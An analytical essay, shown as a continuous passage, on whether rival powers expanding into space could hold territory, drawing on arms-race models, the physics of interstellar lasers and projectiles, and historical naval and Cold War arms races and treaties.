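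Anarchy can be harsh even when m is below 1. If Arden always spends twice as large a fraction of its resources on fighting as Brule does, their holdings settle at a ratio of

2^(m/(1 − m))

At m = 0.5 the ratio is two to one. At m = 0.9 it is 512 to one, which leaves Brule with less than one system. Equal rivals can also ruin themselves. If each fights only as much as leaves it the most to live on, it devotes m/(2 − m) of its resources to fighting. Rivals with 50 systems each would then keep the output of 33 systems if m is 0.5, but only 9 if m is 0.9. If each needs the output of 20 to survive, anarchy collapses at m = 0.9.

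Hirshleifer treated each side as a single actor. Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, let the members of each group decide how much to contribute, and found that anarchy can remain stable even when m is well above 1. People tend to leave the fighting to others, which limits how much any group can put into it. A power run by one AI system, or by many copies of it, might not have that limit.

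The ratio formula may also understate how well owners could hold distant property. It implies that an owner who puts no effort into defence loses everything to a rival who makes any effort to take it. Hirshleifer had earlier proposed an alternative in which success depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts, so an undefended owner keeps a share. This may describe star systems better, because an attacker has to use a lot of resources just to reach one.

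### Building until attack no longer pays

Hirshleifer's contestants fight all the time. The political scientist Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, modelled states that can also leave each other alone. In each period, two matched states choose whether to build a unit of arms and then whether to attack. Arms accumulate, and an attack succeeds if the attacker has at least q times as many as the defender. (Fearon calls this number m, but it measures the defender's advantage, not decisiveness.)

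If the states are patient enough and value conquest enough, they both build until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other added none. Each then has the smallest whole number of units greater than 1/(q − 1).

| Arms an attacker needs, relative to the defender | Units each side builds before stopping |
| --- | --- |
| 3 times | 1 |
| 2 times | 2 |
| 1.5 times | 3 |
| 1.1 times | 11 |
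| 1.01 times | 101 |
| Equal numbers | Never stops |

An arms race between equals can therefore end in a stable settlement without a treaty, and it ends sooner when defence is easier. But in a second version of the model, where more arms gradually improve the odds of winning, evenly matched states sometimes fight at the outset. Suppose a war would destroy 20 of Arden and Brule's hundred systems and give the other 80 to the winner. With even odds, each side can expect 40 on average. Both prefer to build if reaching the stable level of arms uses up the equivalent of 5 of each side's 50 systems, but they prefer to fight now if it uses up 15. Fearon finds that early war is more likely when offence has the advantage and when states value conquest highly.

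A small lead can also be dangerous. Suppose an attacker needs 1.5 times the defender's arms to win, and Arden has five units to Brule's four. If Arden builds one more unit and Brule builds none, Arden can win. If Brule were sure to build, Arden would waste its money by building too. But if Arden never built, Brule could save its money by not building, and then Arden should build. Since no fixed plan works for either side, each has to leave its choice partly to chance, and sometimes Arden will build when Brule has not and be able to win.

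Secrecy raises the level at which the race stops. If each side could add five units unseen, the stopping point in this example would rise from 3 units to 11. News of a build-up travels at least as fast as the fleet it produces, so distance alone does not cause this problem. A defender ten light years away sees each year of open construction before the attack arrives, but has trouble detecting weapons that a rival hides or disguises.

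### Why a middling advantage may be worst

Political scientists have argued for decades about how the offence-defence balance affects peace. In 1978 Robert Jervis described the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe. He argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. In 1998 Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann proposed measuring the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. If Brule spends 10 units guarding a system and Arden would need 30 to take it, the balance is three to one in Brule's favour.

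Some scholars count only technology in such a measure, while others include geography, tactics and morale. The same tanks were more useful for attack when Germany grouped them in fast, independent divisions than when armies tied them to the pace of infantry.

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* that an intermediate balance between offence and defence can be worse than either extreme, whereas most of this literature treats any shift towards offence as bad. When defence is very strong, a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. As attacking becomes easier, each side has to spend more to deter the other, until deterrence fails and they fight. Wars are most expensive when attackers and defenders have about the same chance of winning, because extra weapons then improve a side's odds the most. If offence is stronger still, wars are short,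 and the winner no longer has a rival to arm against.

One of their examples is Japan, where warlords who could not conquer and hold large areas fought each other from about 1467. Around 1600, new weapons and better-organised armies allowed three successive leaders to unite the country, which then had more than two centuries of peace.

Even so, an offensive advantage would be undesirable. Bressler and colleagues stress that states do best when defence is very strong, and that a voluntary federation would end the rivalry without the war. Leaders also tend to overestimate how easily they can win. Austria-Hungary expected a quick victory over Serbia in 1914, as Germany did over the Soviet Union in 1941.

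For a race in space, the finding means that owners with a modest defensive advantage could keep their borders but still spend much of what they owned on guarding them.

### Beams across light years

One respondent to Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence would dominate in space at "perhaps like 80%", but gave no calculation. Forethought's case for permanent borders doesn't include one either.

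Others have worked out parts of the problem. The physicist Luke Campbell advised on Kurzgesagt's *Sources*, the notes to an educational video about aliens who attack Earth from 42 light years away. Their main weapon is a laser made from a Dyson swarm. A laser beam spreads as it travels, and its width on arrival is

w = (4/π) × λD / A

where λ is the wavelength of the light, D the distance and A the width of the array that sends it. Green light from a one-metre laser would be almost 20,000 times as wide as Earth after 42 light years. An array 20 kilometres wide could keep the beam to the size of Earth. If the aliens put 1 per cent of their star's output into it, the side of the planet facing them would receive about three million times the intensity of sunlight.

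The laser beam arrives without warning because nothing travels faster than light. Its owner may not have built the laser as a weapon, since a swarm that sends power to its home planet by laser already has much of the equipment. A rival would therefore have trouble telling a power station from a weapon. Jervis thought this kind of situation was the most dangerous.

The defender's best protection is to move. An attacker sees its target where it was when the light left it, and the beam takes just as long to travel back. If a spacecraft changes its speed by one metre per second, a slow walking pace, just after that light leaves, it will be at least two metres from its predicted position when the beam arrives for every light-second between them.

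| Distance to the attacker | Age of the attacker's information when the beam arrives | How far the craft is from where the attacker expects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moon to Earth | 2.6 seconds | 2.6 metres |
| Jupiter to Earth | 86 minutes | 5 kilometres |
| Nearest star | 8.5 years | 270,000 kilometres |
| 42 light years | 84 years | 2.7 million kilometres |
| Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy | 5 million years | 160 billion kilometres |

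In a 2026 talk, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours described a war between two galaxies, each able to use all its stars. An attacker might concentrate 10³⁵ watts on a single planet, enough to tear Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second. (Wiblin's figure of a few microseconds is too short.) But a careful defender would take the hydrogen out of its stars and spread it among billions of habitats that changed course at random. The attacker would then waste nearly all its energy on empty space.

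Most plans for using a star's light don't allow this, because planets can't dodge and solar collectors have to stay near their star. Suppose Arden turns a third of a Sun-like star's output into a beam and sweeps it over Brule's swarm, covering a ten-thousandth of the swarm's face at a time. If the swarm is as far out as Mercury, each patch receives about 13,000 times its normal sunlight. Iron mirrors of the thickness Armstrong and Sandberg assumed would melt in about half a second, even if they reflected nine-tenths of the light. At that rate, the beam could cross the whole face in a little over an hour.

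The wealth that is easiest to collect in space may also be the easiest to destroy. A power that wanted to be safe would have to scatter its wealth, losing some efficiency, or rely on hidden weapons to retaliate.

### Projectiles and warning

A fast projectile, unlike a beam, can correct its aim on the way, and it needs no explosive. Philip Lubin calculated in *A Roadmap to Interstellar Flight* (2016) that each kilogram of a spacecraft moving at 30 per cent of light speed carries about as much energy as a million tonnes of TNT. That is about 200 times the energy a hydrogen bomb releases per kilogram.

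Projectiles are slower than light, so a defender who sees the launch has some time to prepare. If v is the projectile's speed as a fraction of light speed and D is the distance in light years, the warning in years is

D × (1/v − 1)

An attacker can shorten the warning by launching faster, but at a rapidly rising cost.

| Speed (share of light speed) | Warning at 42 light years | Energy per kilogram, relative to 50% |
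| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 42 years | 1 |
| 90% | 4.7 years | 8 |
| 99% | 5 months | 39 |
| 99.7% | 46 days | 77 |
| 99.9999996% | 5 seconds | 71,000 |

The last row gives the speed of Kurzgesagt's missiles. Each 300-kilogram warhead would hit with about the energy of the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. Earth would also get a few days' notice, because the missiles' engines are visible while they accelerate. But the attack would take far longer to prepare than Kurzgesagt's notes suggest. The notes allow 102.5 days for the aliens' swarm to make antimatter for a thousand missiles, which is only enough time if the warheads weigh one kilogram each. For 300-kilogram warheads, it would take 84 years. Sandberg's work on heating suggests another problem, since a compact iron probe would start to melt at about 99.7 per cent of light speed.

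At lower speeds the defender needs far less energy than the attacker, because it only has to push the projectile off course. Suppose a 300-kilogram projectile is heading for Earth at 90 per cent of light speed, and the defender hits it from the side with a laser when it is ten light days away. A sideways speed of about 7 metres per second is enough to make it miss. Even if the laser only pushed with the pressure of its light, this would take about one 25-millionth of the energy needed to launch the projectile.

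The projectile could steer back, but only until its fuel ran out. Finding it would be the harder task, because it would be small, cold and dark, and ten light days is about 1,700 times the distance from Earth to the Sun. Wiblin expects huge networks of telescopes and sentinel probes to find it, but doesn't estimate how far away they could detect one. An attacker could also send millions of projectiles at once. The defender does have an energy advantage, but it is unclear whether it could use it.

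### Destroying a system and taking it

An attacker who wants territory has to send something that can stop and settle. A fleet crossing 42 light years at a quarter of the speed of light would take 168 years, and would set out with information already 42 years old. Kurzgesagt points out that such a fleet arriving in 2023 would have prepared to fight the armies of 1813. The fleet would also have to carry fuel to stop, and its braking engines would point at the defenders and reveal its position.

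Defenders can rebuild with local resources. If a beam destroyed Brule's swarm but missed a few hidden factories, then at the pace Armstrong and Sandberg assume, Brule could rebuild most of the swarm before anything launched at the same time as the beam could arrive. Arden would do better to launch its settlers decades earlier, so that they landed just after the beam struck. But Brule might then see them braking, and would still start with more machines already there.

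This makes conquest look much harder than destruction, so attacks for profit might be rare. Even an AI system that only wanted to make paperclips would usually get more of them by using its own galaxy than by invading another. Wiblin therefore expects each galaxy to remain with whoever settled it first. A rival that attacked out of hatred or fear would care less about the resources it spent, and might be satisfied with destroying the territory.

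Wiblin's patchwork also depends on both sides being mature and ready for war. A young civilisation on one planet, or one that has just built its first swarm, has everything it owns in places an enemy can predict. An older rival might decide to strike before the younger one spread out, because the target would never again be so easy to destroy. Fearon's matched states, by contrast, fight early to avoid the cost of an arms race.

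### Attacks that weigh nothing

An attacker might be able to take over a colony by radio, without damaging anything. Forethought describes small probes that build a radio telescope on arrival and wait for further instructions, and Shulman's probes might do the same. Anyone who could forge those instructions could control the colony. The colony could refuse all outside instructions, but then its founders would lose control of it too.

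Persuasion would work on settlers who can change their minds. Carlsmith raises the possibility that some values are easier to talk people into than others, so one side would gain converts however well the other guarded its borders. Distance would delay both kinds of attack but not otherwise make them harder. Nobody has produced a calculation for them comparable to those for beams and projectiles, and an estimate of 80 per cent for defence has to account for them too.

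The same respondent to Carlsmith mentioned vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the basic state of space that would spread and destroy everything it reached. If someone could set it off deliberately, a power with few resources could ruin everyone. Holders of territory could then protect themselves only by policing everywhere, because guarding their own systems would not stop it.

### Orbits and lunar sites

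Distance protects star systems, but it does little to protect the places that rivals would claim first. A missile can reach a satellite in low Earth orbit within minutes of launch. A one-kilogram fragment that hits at 10 kilometres per second has the energy of about 12 kilograms of TNT. A base on the Moon stays in one place, and light from Earth reaches it in little more than a second. Its owners could bury the living quarters, but not the solar panels or the launch pads.

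Military writers disagree about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in orbit. Goodman, in *Offensive Dominance in Space*, argues that better weapons, more mobile spacecraft and better tracking all favour the attacker and make conflict more likely. An article in The Space Review argues that defenders have the advantage, citing the Prussian strategist Carl von Clausewitz's claim that defence is the stronger form of war. An article in Inkstick, a security policy magazine, also favours the defender, because an enemy would have to destroy a very large number of satellites to disable a network of thousands.

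That is a good argument about keeping a service running, but holding territory is different. A network can survive the loss of hundreds of satellites even if its owner could not protect any one of them. Debris from the fighting could also make the orbit useless to both sides. States already use satellites to spy on, threaten and outmanoeuvre each other without open war. The Council on Geostrategy's *Embracing orbital warfare* argues that this already counts as orbital warfare.

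Two powers racing for the stars would therefore begin where each could most easily hurt the other. Either could try to destroy the other's launchers before they launched anything, and neither could protect itself by moving a few kilometres. A colony safe 42 light years away would not help a government that had lost its factories at home, unless the colony could carry on alone.

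## How past arms races ended

Rivals who can still reach each other's launch sites and factories are in much the same position as the great powers of the last two centuries. Those powers repeatedly built up arms against each other, and most of these build-ups ended long enough ago that their aftermath is known.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, devised the best-known mathematical model of an arms race. If x and y are two countries' levels of arms, then

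dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, a and b measure how much the cost of its own arms holds it back, and g and h stand for its grievances. Both countries' arms settle at a steady level if

ab > kl

Suppose Arden and Brule each have a grievance of 10 and a cost restraint of 0.5. If the strength of each side's reaction to the other's arms is 0.3, both stop building at 10 / (0.5 − 0.3), or 50 units. If it is 0.4, they stop at 100 units. If it is 0.6, they never stop, and if they start with 50 units each, both have more than 300 within ten years.

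Goodwill counts as a negative grievance. If Arden and Brule each react with a strength of 0.6 and have a grievance of −10, both disarm if each starts below 100 units, and both race if each starts above that level.

Richardson applied the model to France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. The four countries' combined military spending rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913, and each year it grew by about 0.73 times the amount by which it exceeded £194 million. If he was right, the race was unstable, but spending in 1909 was only just above the level at which the countries might have disarmed.

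The fit is impressive, but it rests on only four yearly increases. The four countries also went through the same crises over Morocco and the Balkans, so they may have been reacting to events as much as to each other's budgets. Later attempts to fit such models also had problems. Rattinger, in *War to War to War*, found serious shortcomings in an earlier researcher's interpretation of a model fitted to the numbers of Arab and Israeli combat aircraft between 1949 and 1968.

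### Do arms races lead to war?

Richardson's equations describe how arms grow, but don't predict when anyone will fight. In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Wallace (1979) studied when arms races lead to war, using 99 serious disputes between major powers since 1816. He estimated how fast each power's military spending had been growing before the dispute, and multiplied the two rates to get an index of how hard they were racing. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes that came after an arms race (82 per cent), and 3 of the other 71 (4 per cent).

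Critics objected to how Wallace had counted. Erich Weede pointed out that Wallace had split large wars into pairs of countries, so a war of three countries against two would count as six wars, and the two world wars greatly influenced the result. Diehl (1983), in a paper also called *Arms Races and Escalation*, objected that the index could be high when only one side was arming quickly. He counted a race only if both sides were building up, and merged the pairs that belonged to the same war. By this count, war followed about a quarter of the disputes that came after a mutual build-up and about an eighth of the others. Only three wars came after a mutual build-up, so the difference could easily have been due to chance.

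Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried several ways of measuring arms races and several lists of disputes. Arms races were associated with war in every combination, and leaving out the pairs of disputing states from the world wars made little difference. In one test, war followed 14 of the 53 disputes that came after an arms race (26 per cent) and 17 of the 204 others (8 per cent). This gap is much smaller than Wallace's but still substantial.

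All these studies start from disputes, so they miss any arms race that prevented a dispute. In 2005 Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison avoided this problem by listing the arms races between rival states and then checking what followed. They found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely. Benmelech and Monteiro find that even sharp increases in military spending add only modestly to deterrence.

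It is still possible that arms races do not cause wars at all, because hostile states may be more likely both to arm and to fight. An enduring rivalry is a pair of states that clash repeatedly over decades. Suppose that 30 per cent of disputes between enduring rivals lead to war, compared with 5 per cent of disputes between other states, and that arms races make no difference to either figure. If enduring rivals also race more often, the totals could look like this:

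| | Disputes after an arms race | Of these, wars | Other disputes | Of these, wars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enduring rivals | 60 | 18 (30%) | 40 | 12 (30%) |
| Other states | 20 | 1 (5%) | 180 | 9 (5%) |
| All | 80 | 19 (24%) | 220 | 21 (10%) |

Anyone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that arms races more than double the risk of war. This invented gap is nearly as large as the one in Sample's test.

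Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, called for research that could tell a real effect from one like this. In 2011 Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl accounted for rivalry and found that arms races were associated with a higher risk of war only between states that were already rivals. This suggests that a build-up can make a bad relationship more dangerous, but is much less dangerous between states with little to fight about. The finding doesn't prove that the arms themselves raise the risk, since rivals may arm when they already expect a war. Nioutsikos thinks the debate has reached a stalemate, and proposes studying individual build-ups to find out why each side was arming.

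Even on the least favorable reading of the evidence, arms races do not usually lead to war. In Sample's test, 39 of the 53 disputes that followed an arms race ended without war.

### Thirteen races

In *Arms Races*, the political scientist Huntington (1958) listed thirteen races since 1840, counting only peacetime build-ups in which two states or alliances each responded to the other. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted the essay in 1987, its editor added how each race had ended. Five led to war, three ended in an agreement, four "petered out", and the Soviet-American race was still going on.

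"Petered out" covers several different endings. In some cases one side gave up, in others it moved its money to another kind of weapon, and in others a rival collapsed. The list looks like this if these are separated:

| Ending | Races | Average length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| War | France and Germany on land (1911–14 and 1934–39); Germany and the Soviet Union on land (1934–41); Germany and Britain in the air (1934–39); the United States and Japan at sea (1934–41) | 5 years |
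| Agreement | Argentina and Chile (1890–1902), Britain and the United States (1916–30), and Japan and the United States (1916–22), all at sea | 11 years |
| One side gave up | France and Britain at sea (1840–66) | 26 years |
| Move to another kind of weapon | France and Germany on land (1874–94); Germany and Britain at sea (1898–1912) | 17 years |
| Collapse of a rival | Britain against France and Russia at sea (1884–1904); the United States and the Soviet Union (1946–91) | 33 years |

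Some of these labels are debatable. Britain's race with France and Russia ended partly because Japan destroyed most of the Russian fleet in 1904 and 1905, and partly because Britain and France settled their colonial quarrels.

Huntington concluded that an arms race is most dangerous at the beginning. The state that is losing its lead may attack while it still can, or may do nothing for years and then rearm in a panic. If both sides get through this period, they get used to each other's regular increases. In Fearon's model, evenly matched rivals also fight early or not at all, but those that fight do so to avoid the cost of the race.

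The list only weakly supports this idea. The five races that ended in war led to only two wars, and four of them began in 1934, after governments that wanted to overturn the existing order had taken power in Germany and Japan. Those races may have been short because war was already likely, not because young races are more dangerous.

Huntington also distinguished races in numbers from races in new weapons. A race in numbers tends to produce a winner, because the richer or more determined side eventually gets too far ahead to catch. A new weapon makes old stocks less valuable and lets the weaker side start again. He thought races in new weapons were safer because they keep the two sides closer to equal and don't require ever larger armies.

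France tried to catch up with Britain at sea by building new kinds of warship. For nearly a century its navy had been about two-thirds the size of the British one. In 1852 Britain had 73 sailing ships of the line and France had 45, but France put its effort into steam, and by 1858 each had 29 steam-powered ones. France then turned to ironclads, wooden or iron warships protected by armour. In May 1861 it had 15 built or under construction and Britain had seven. Britain overcame this lead because it had more industry, and by 1866 it had 19 ironclads to France's 13. The ratio was back to roughly three to two, and France stopped trying to change it. Both navies' spending stayed almost constant until 1884.

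Britain and France never negotiated over their fleets. *To Arms Control or Not* (2010) compares them with the United States and the Soviet Union, which negotiated over arms for decades, and suggests that Britain and France kept their naval rivalry largely separate from the rest of their diplomacy. A race can therefore end without a treaty, but this one took 26 years to return to its starting ratio.

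### The Great Lakes

Britain and the United States ended a naval arms race with one of the longest-lasting arms agreements. During the War of 1812, both built warships on the lakes between the United States and Canada. In 1814 Britain launched the *St Lawrence* on Lake Ontario with 112 guns, more than Nelson's flagship had carried at Trafalgar. The Americans began two ships of similar size, but the war ended before they could finish them.

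In April 1817 Richard Rush, the acting American secretary of state, and Charles Bagot, the British minister in Washington, agreed to limit their countries' fleets on the lakes. Each country could keep one vessel on Lake Ontario, one on Lake Champlain and two on the upper lakes. No vessel could exceed 100 tons or carry more than one 18-pound gun, and either side could withdraw with six months' notice.

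Neither side gave up much, because rapids and waterfalls cut Lake Ontario off from the sea for large warships, so the fleets there could not be used against anyone else. Huntington thinks the agreement merely confirmed the political settlement that had ended the war. But the peace treaty had not limited warships, and without the agreement each side would have had reason to keep its fleet ready.

For decades the two sides continued to prepare for war on land. Britain built a large fort at Kingston and a canal that would let supplies reach it without passing along the border. The Americans built a fort on Lake Champlain. Both also strained the limits on ships. Britain armed extra vessels after rebellions in Canada in 1837, and in 1843 the Americans launched the *Michigan*, an iron steamer several times heavier than the agreement allowed. In 1864, after Confederate agents operating from Canada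 had seized a steamer on Lake Erie, the United States gave notice that it would withdraw from the agreement, but it reversed that decision the following March.

The agreement is still in force more than two centuries later. It survived early violations because neither government wanted another war enough to exploit them, and relations improved greatly after the two countries settled their main disputes in 1871. The agreement is therefore better evidence that limits can help preserve a peace than that they can create one. The case also differs from Huntington's races because the heaviest arms buildup took place during a war.

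### Argentina and Chile

Argentina and Chile reached their agreement before fighting began. They disagreed about where their border ran through the Andes, and from the late 1880s both bought warships from European yards. In 1899 their presidents agreed to restrict spending, but the dispute flared up again two years later. Chile ordered two battleships from Britain, and Argentina ordered two armoured cruisers from Italy.

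By 1901, neither Chile nor Argentina could easily afford to continue their naval arms race. In August of that year, the Chilean president told the American minister that Chile would soon have to use its weapons or reduce them. In May 1902, with British mediation, the two countries signed the Pacts of May. They gave up the ships they had on order and agreed to reduce their fleets. For five years, neither would buy a warship without giving the other 18 months' notice. They also accepted arbitration over the border, and Britain's King Edward VII gave his decision that November.

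Huntington thinks the cost ended the race because it burdened both sides about equally. If a race exhausts only one side, the other has a reason to continue. When Russia proposed a freeze on military budgets in 1899, partly because its finances were in trouble, a German delegate answered that Germans were growing richer every year and could afford their army.

The limits on ships lasted only a few years before a third country, Brazil, upset them by ordering powerful new battleships. British builders laid down the first in 1907. Argentina responded by ordering two of its own, and Chile did the same. *Naval arms race* dates this second race from 1907 to 1914, when the First World War cut off supplies from Europe. The peace between Argentina and Chile lasted much longer than the limits on arms. They have never fought a war with each other, though they came close in 1978 over islands at the tip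 of South America.

### Britain and Germany

Germany's naval race with Britain also ended without fighting, but two years later the countries were at war. The German naval minister, Alfred von Tirpitz, wanted a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's. He believed Britain would not risk fighting such a fleet, because even a victory could leave it too weak to face France and Russia. According to *Strategy and Arms Races* (Echevarria, 2015), Tirpitz hoped this threat would make Britain share its influence overseas. A law of 1898 provided for 19 battleships, and a second law in 1900 doubled that to 38.

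In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which was so fast and heavily armed that it made every older battleship obsolete. Britain gave up a large lead, since it had 63 of the older ships to Germany's 26. But other navies were already planning ships like *Dreadnought*, and moving first gave Britain a head start. Germany came closest in 1911, when its strength in the new ships reached 64 per cent of Britain's.

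Tirpitz had therefore almost reached his ratio, but it no longer gave Germany what he wanted. Britain had allied with Japan in 1902 and had settled its disputes with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907. Britain no longer had to fear that those countries would attack after a battle with Germany had weakened its fleet, and it could bring ships home from distant seas.

Britain and Germany held talks between 1906 and 1912 but reached no agreement. Britain made most of the proposals, and the Germans saw them as attempts to stop the race while Britain was ahead. Germany then turned to its army, which faced France and Russia. In 1912 and 1913 its parliament approved 166,000 more soldiers. Tirpitz accepted that Britain would keep 16 of the largest ships for every 10 of Germany's, and by mid-1913 the naval race was over.

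The build-up on land was more dangerous. By 1914 German officials estimated that the French army had 121,000 more men than their own, while the French estimated that the German army had 134,000 more than theirs. The two sides agreed about the size of other countries' forces. Germany's retreat at sea kept the peace with Britain for only about two years, until the two countries went to war in August 1914.

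Historians disagree about how far the naval race contributed to the First World War. Niall Ferguson, quoted in Lumen Learning's *Militarism and Jingoism*, argues that Britain won so decisively that the race can hardly count as a cause. Yet Britain's advantage over Germany in total tonnage fell from 3.7:1 in 1900 to 2.1:1 in 1914. Huntington thinks the growth of the German fleet helped to drive Britain towards France and Russia. If so, the race made the war larger despite having ended before the fighting began.

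Echevarria sees the build-up as more an effect than a cause. Governments increased their forces to intimidate each other, and a government that lost a confrontation then enlarged its army. In his view, Germany's army bills owed at least as much to its humiliation over Morocco in 1911 as to fear of Russia's recovery. Either way, the end of one arms race did little good while the political rivalry continued.

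### The Washington Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all planned large new fleets. President Woodrow Wilson had promised to stop the American programme once the powers agreed on limits, according to Encyclopedia.com's *arms race*. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships, the largest kind of warship, many of them unfinished. He then listed 36 British and Japanese ships that he thought should also be scrapped.

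The treaty of February 1922 limited the total tonnage of each country's capital ships and stopped most new construction of them for ten years.

| Country | Share | Limit in tons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 5 | 525,000 |
| Britain | 5 | 525,000 |
| Japan | 3 | 315,000 |
| France | 1.67 | 175,000 |
| Italy | 1.67 | 175,000 |

Japan had wanted 70 per cent of the American total, but American codebreakers learned from Japan's diplomatic telegrams that it would accept 60. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications at most of their bases in the western Pacific. The Japanese fleet could concentrate there, while the American and British fleets had to cover several oceans, so Japan would be strong near home even with a smaller total.

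The competition moved to whatever the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did not limit. The treaty restricted the size of cruisers but not their number, and the powers began building cruisers as large as it allowed. A treaty signed in London in 1930 limited the cruiser fleets of the United States, Britain and Japan. The Washington treaty limited aircraft carriers from the start, but it let countries convert some unfinished capital ships into carriers. Japan converted the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, which were among the six carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941.

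Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Treaty, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. Huntington observes that the treaty's ratio had not changed. Japan's government had accepted it for twelve years, until leaders came to power who would not accept inferiority. The limits on capital ships had lasted almost 15 years, and the three main signatories were at war within another five.

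During those years the treaty saved its members a great deal of money and removed one source of tension. It was part of a wider settlement in which Britain ended its alliance with Japan and the powers made promises about China. Japan broke with that settlement when it invaded Manchuria in 1931, and without the settlement the naval limits were unlikely to last long.

### What agreements change

Britain had kept the world's strongest navy for more than a century, yet at the Washington Naval Conference it accepted equality with the United States, which stronger powers rarely do. Lippert (2025), in *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, examined 29 agreements on non-nuclear forces that rivals signed between 1919 and 2015. He found that 22 kept the existing military balance and seven changed it. In three of those seven, the stronger side accepted equality, and in none did it become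 the weaker side.

Many of the 22 agreements were peace treaties or ceasefires, in which the winner had little reason to give anything up. Lippert also left out proposals that failed, so his figures can't show how often a weaker state asked for a better balance and got nothing. They do suggest that a state is unlikely to overtake its rival by treaty.

Lippert expected the stronger side to make concessions mainly when it was short of money or other resources. His table partly supports this. The balance changed in five of the nine agreements that the stronger side signed when it was short of resources, but in only two of the other 20. One of those two was the naval agreement of 1935, in which Britain allowed Germany to increase its fleet from about 14 per cent of Britain's tonnage to 35 per cent. Britain hoped to improve relations and limit German naval building. Hitler renounced the agreement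 in April 1939, about four months before the war.

Britain also gave up a lead at Washington that it would probably have lost anyway, because the United States had the money to outbuild it. It may therefore be hard to persuade a fast-growing rival to accept a treaty that preserves the current balance, as Japan's departure showed and the commitment problem would suggest.

How long an agreement lasts may depend on what it limits. By Lippert's count, ten of the 29 agreements are still in force. Four of those ten date from before the Second World War, and all four restrict military activity in particular places: the Arctic islands of Spitsbergen, the Åland Islands in the Baltic, the Greek and Turkish islands of the eastern Aegean, and the Turkish Straits. The four treaties of that period that limited whole navies have all lapsed. A rule about a place can last through several generations of weapons,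 even as new ones such as carriers make limits on battleships matter less. But some agreements about particular places have lapsed too, such as those that demilitarised the border region of Thrace and the city of Tangier.

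## The Cold War: settled spheres and continued arming

The longest race on Huntington's list, between the United States and the Soviet Union, lasted from 1946 to 1991. For more than half of that time, they had little left to settle about who controlled which part of Europe, but they kept building weapons and backed opposite sides in wars on other continents.

### Dividing Europe

In 1945 the American and Soviet armies met in the middle of Germany. The victors split the country into four occupation zones and split Berlin, about 160 kilometres inside the Soviet zone, into four sectors. By 1949 the three western zones had become West Germany and the Soviet zone East Germany. Each half of Europe then became a sphere, a region that rivals openly or tacitly accept as under one side's control. When Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary in 1956, the United States protested but did not intervene.

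Berlin was harder to settle. Western troops held half the city, and about 2.7 million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, many of them through Berlin. In November 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to leave the city. He let the deadline pass, then renewed the threat in 1961. That August East Germany closed the border and began to build the Berlin Wall. In October American and Soviet tanks faced each other at a crossing point for most of a day before both sides pulled back.

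The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues in *A Constructed Peace* (1999) that the deeper quarrel was about German power. On his account, Soviet leaders feared above all that West Germany would get nuclear weapons, and they put pressure on Berlin because the West was weakest there. By 1963 the powers had reached an arrangement that they never signed as a whole. American troops stayed in West Germany, so it had less need for its own bomb. West Germany also joined a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. In return, the Soviet Union stopped threatening West Berlin. Each part depended on the others, because an American withdrawal would have given West Germany a reason to build a bomb and the Soviet Union a reason to stop it from doing so.

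Other historians give less weight to the bomb. Hope Harrison has used East German and Soviet records to show how hard East Germany's leader pressed Khrushchev to close the border. Whatever drove the crisis, Berlin never had another like it.

Formal recognition came later. In 1971 the four occupying powers agreed on access to West Berlin, and in 1972 the two German states signed a treaty with each other. At Helsinki in August 1975, 35 states agreed not to change Europe's borders by force, though West Germany had insisted that peaceful changes remain possible. The agreement also included promises about human rights, and dissidents in the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia soon formed groups to publicise their governments' violations.

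### More warheads and more distant wars

The settlement in Europe did not slow the arms race. The two sides together had about 32,000 nuclear warheads in 1963 and about 63,000 by 1986.

| Year | American stockpile | Soviet or Russian stockpile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1960 | 18,600 | 1,600 |
| 1970 | 26,000 | 11,600 |
| 1980 | 24,100 | 30,100 |
| 1990 | 21,400 | 33,000 |
| 2026 | 3,700 | 4,400 |

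The American figures up to 1990 are official, and the Soviet ones are outside estimates. The latest figures are estimates by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) gives the Russian figure, and The Washington Times (2026) reported the American one. None of these totals includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). But as it scrapped short-range weapons, the United States increased its warheads on long-range missiles and bombers from roughly 4,000 in 1970 to roughly 10,000 in the early 1980s. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, calculate that the two superpowers had built about 97 per cent of the roughly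 125,000 warheads made worldwide since 1945.

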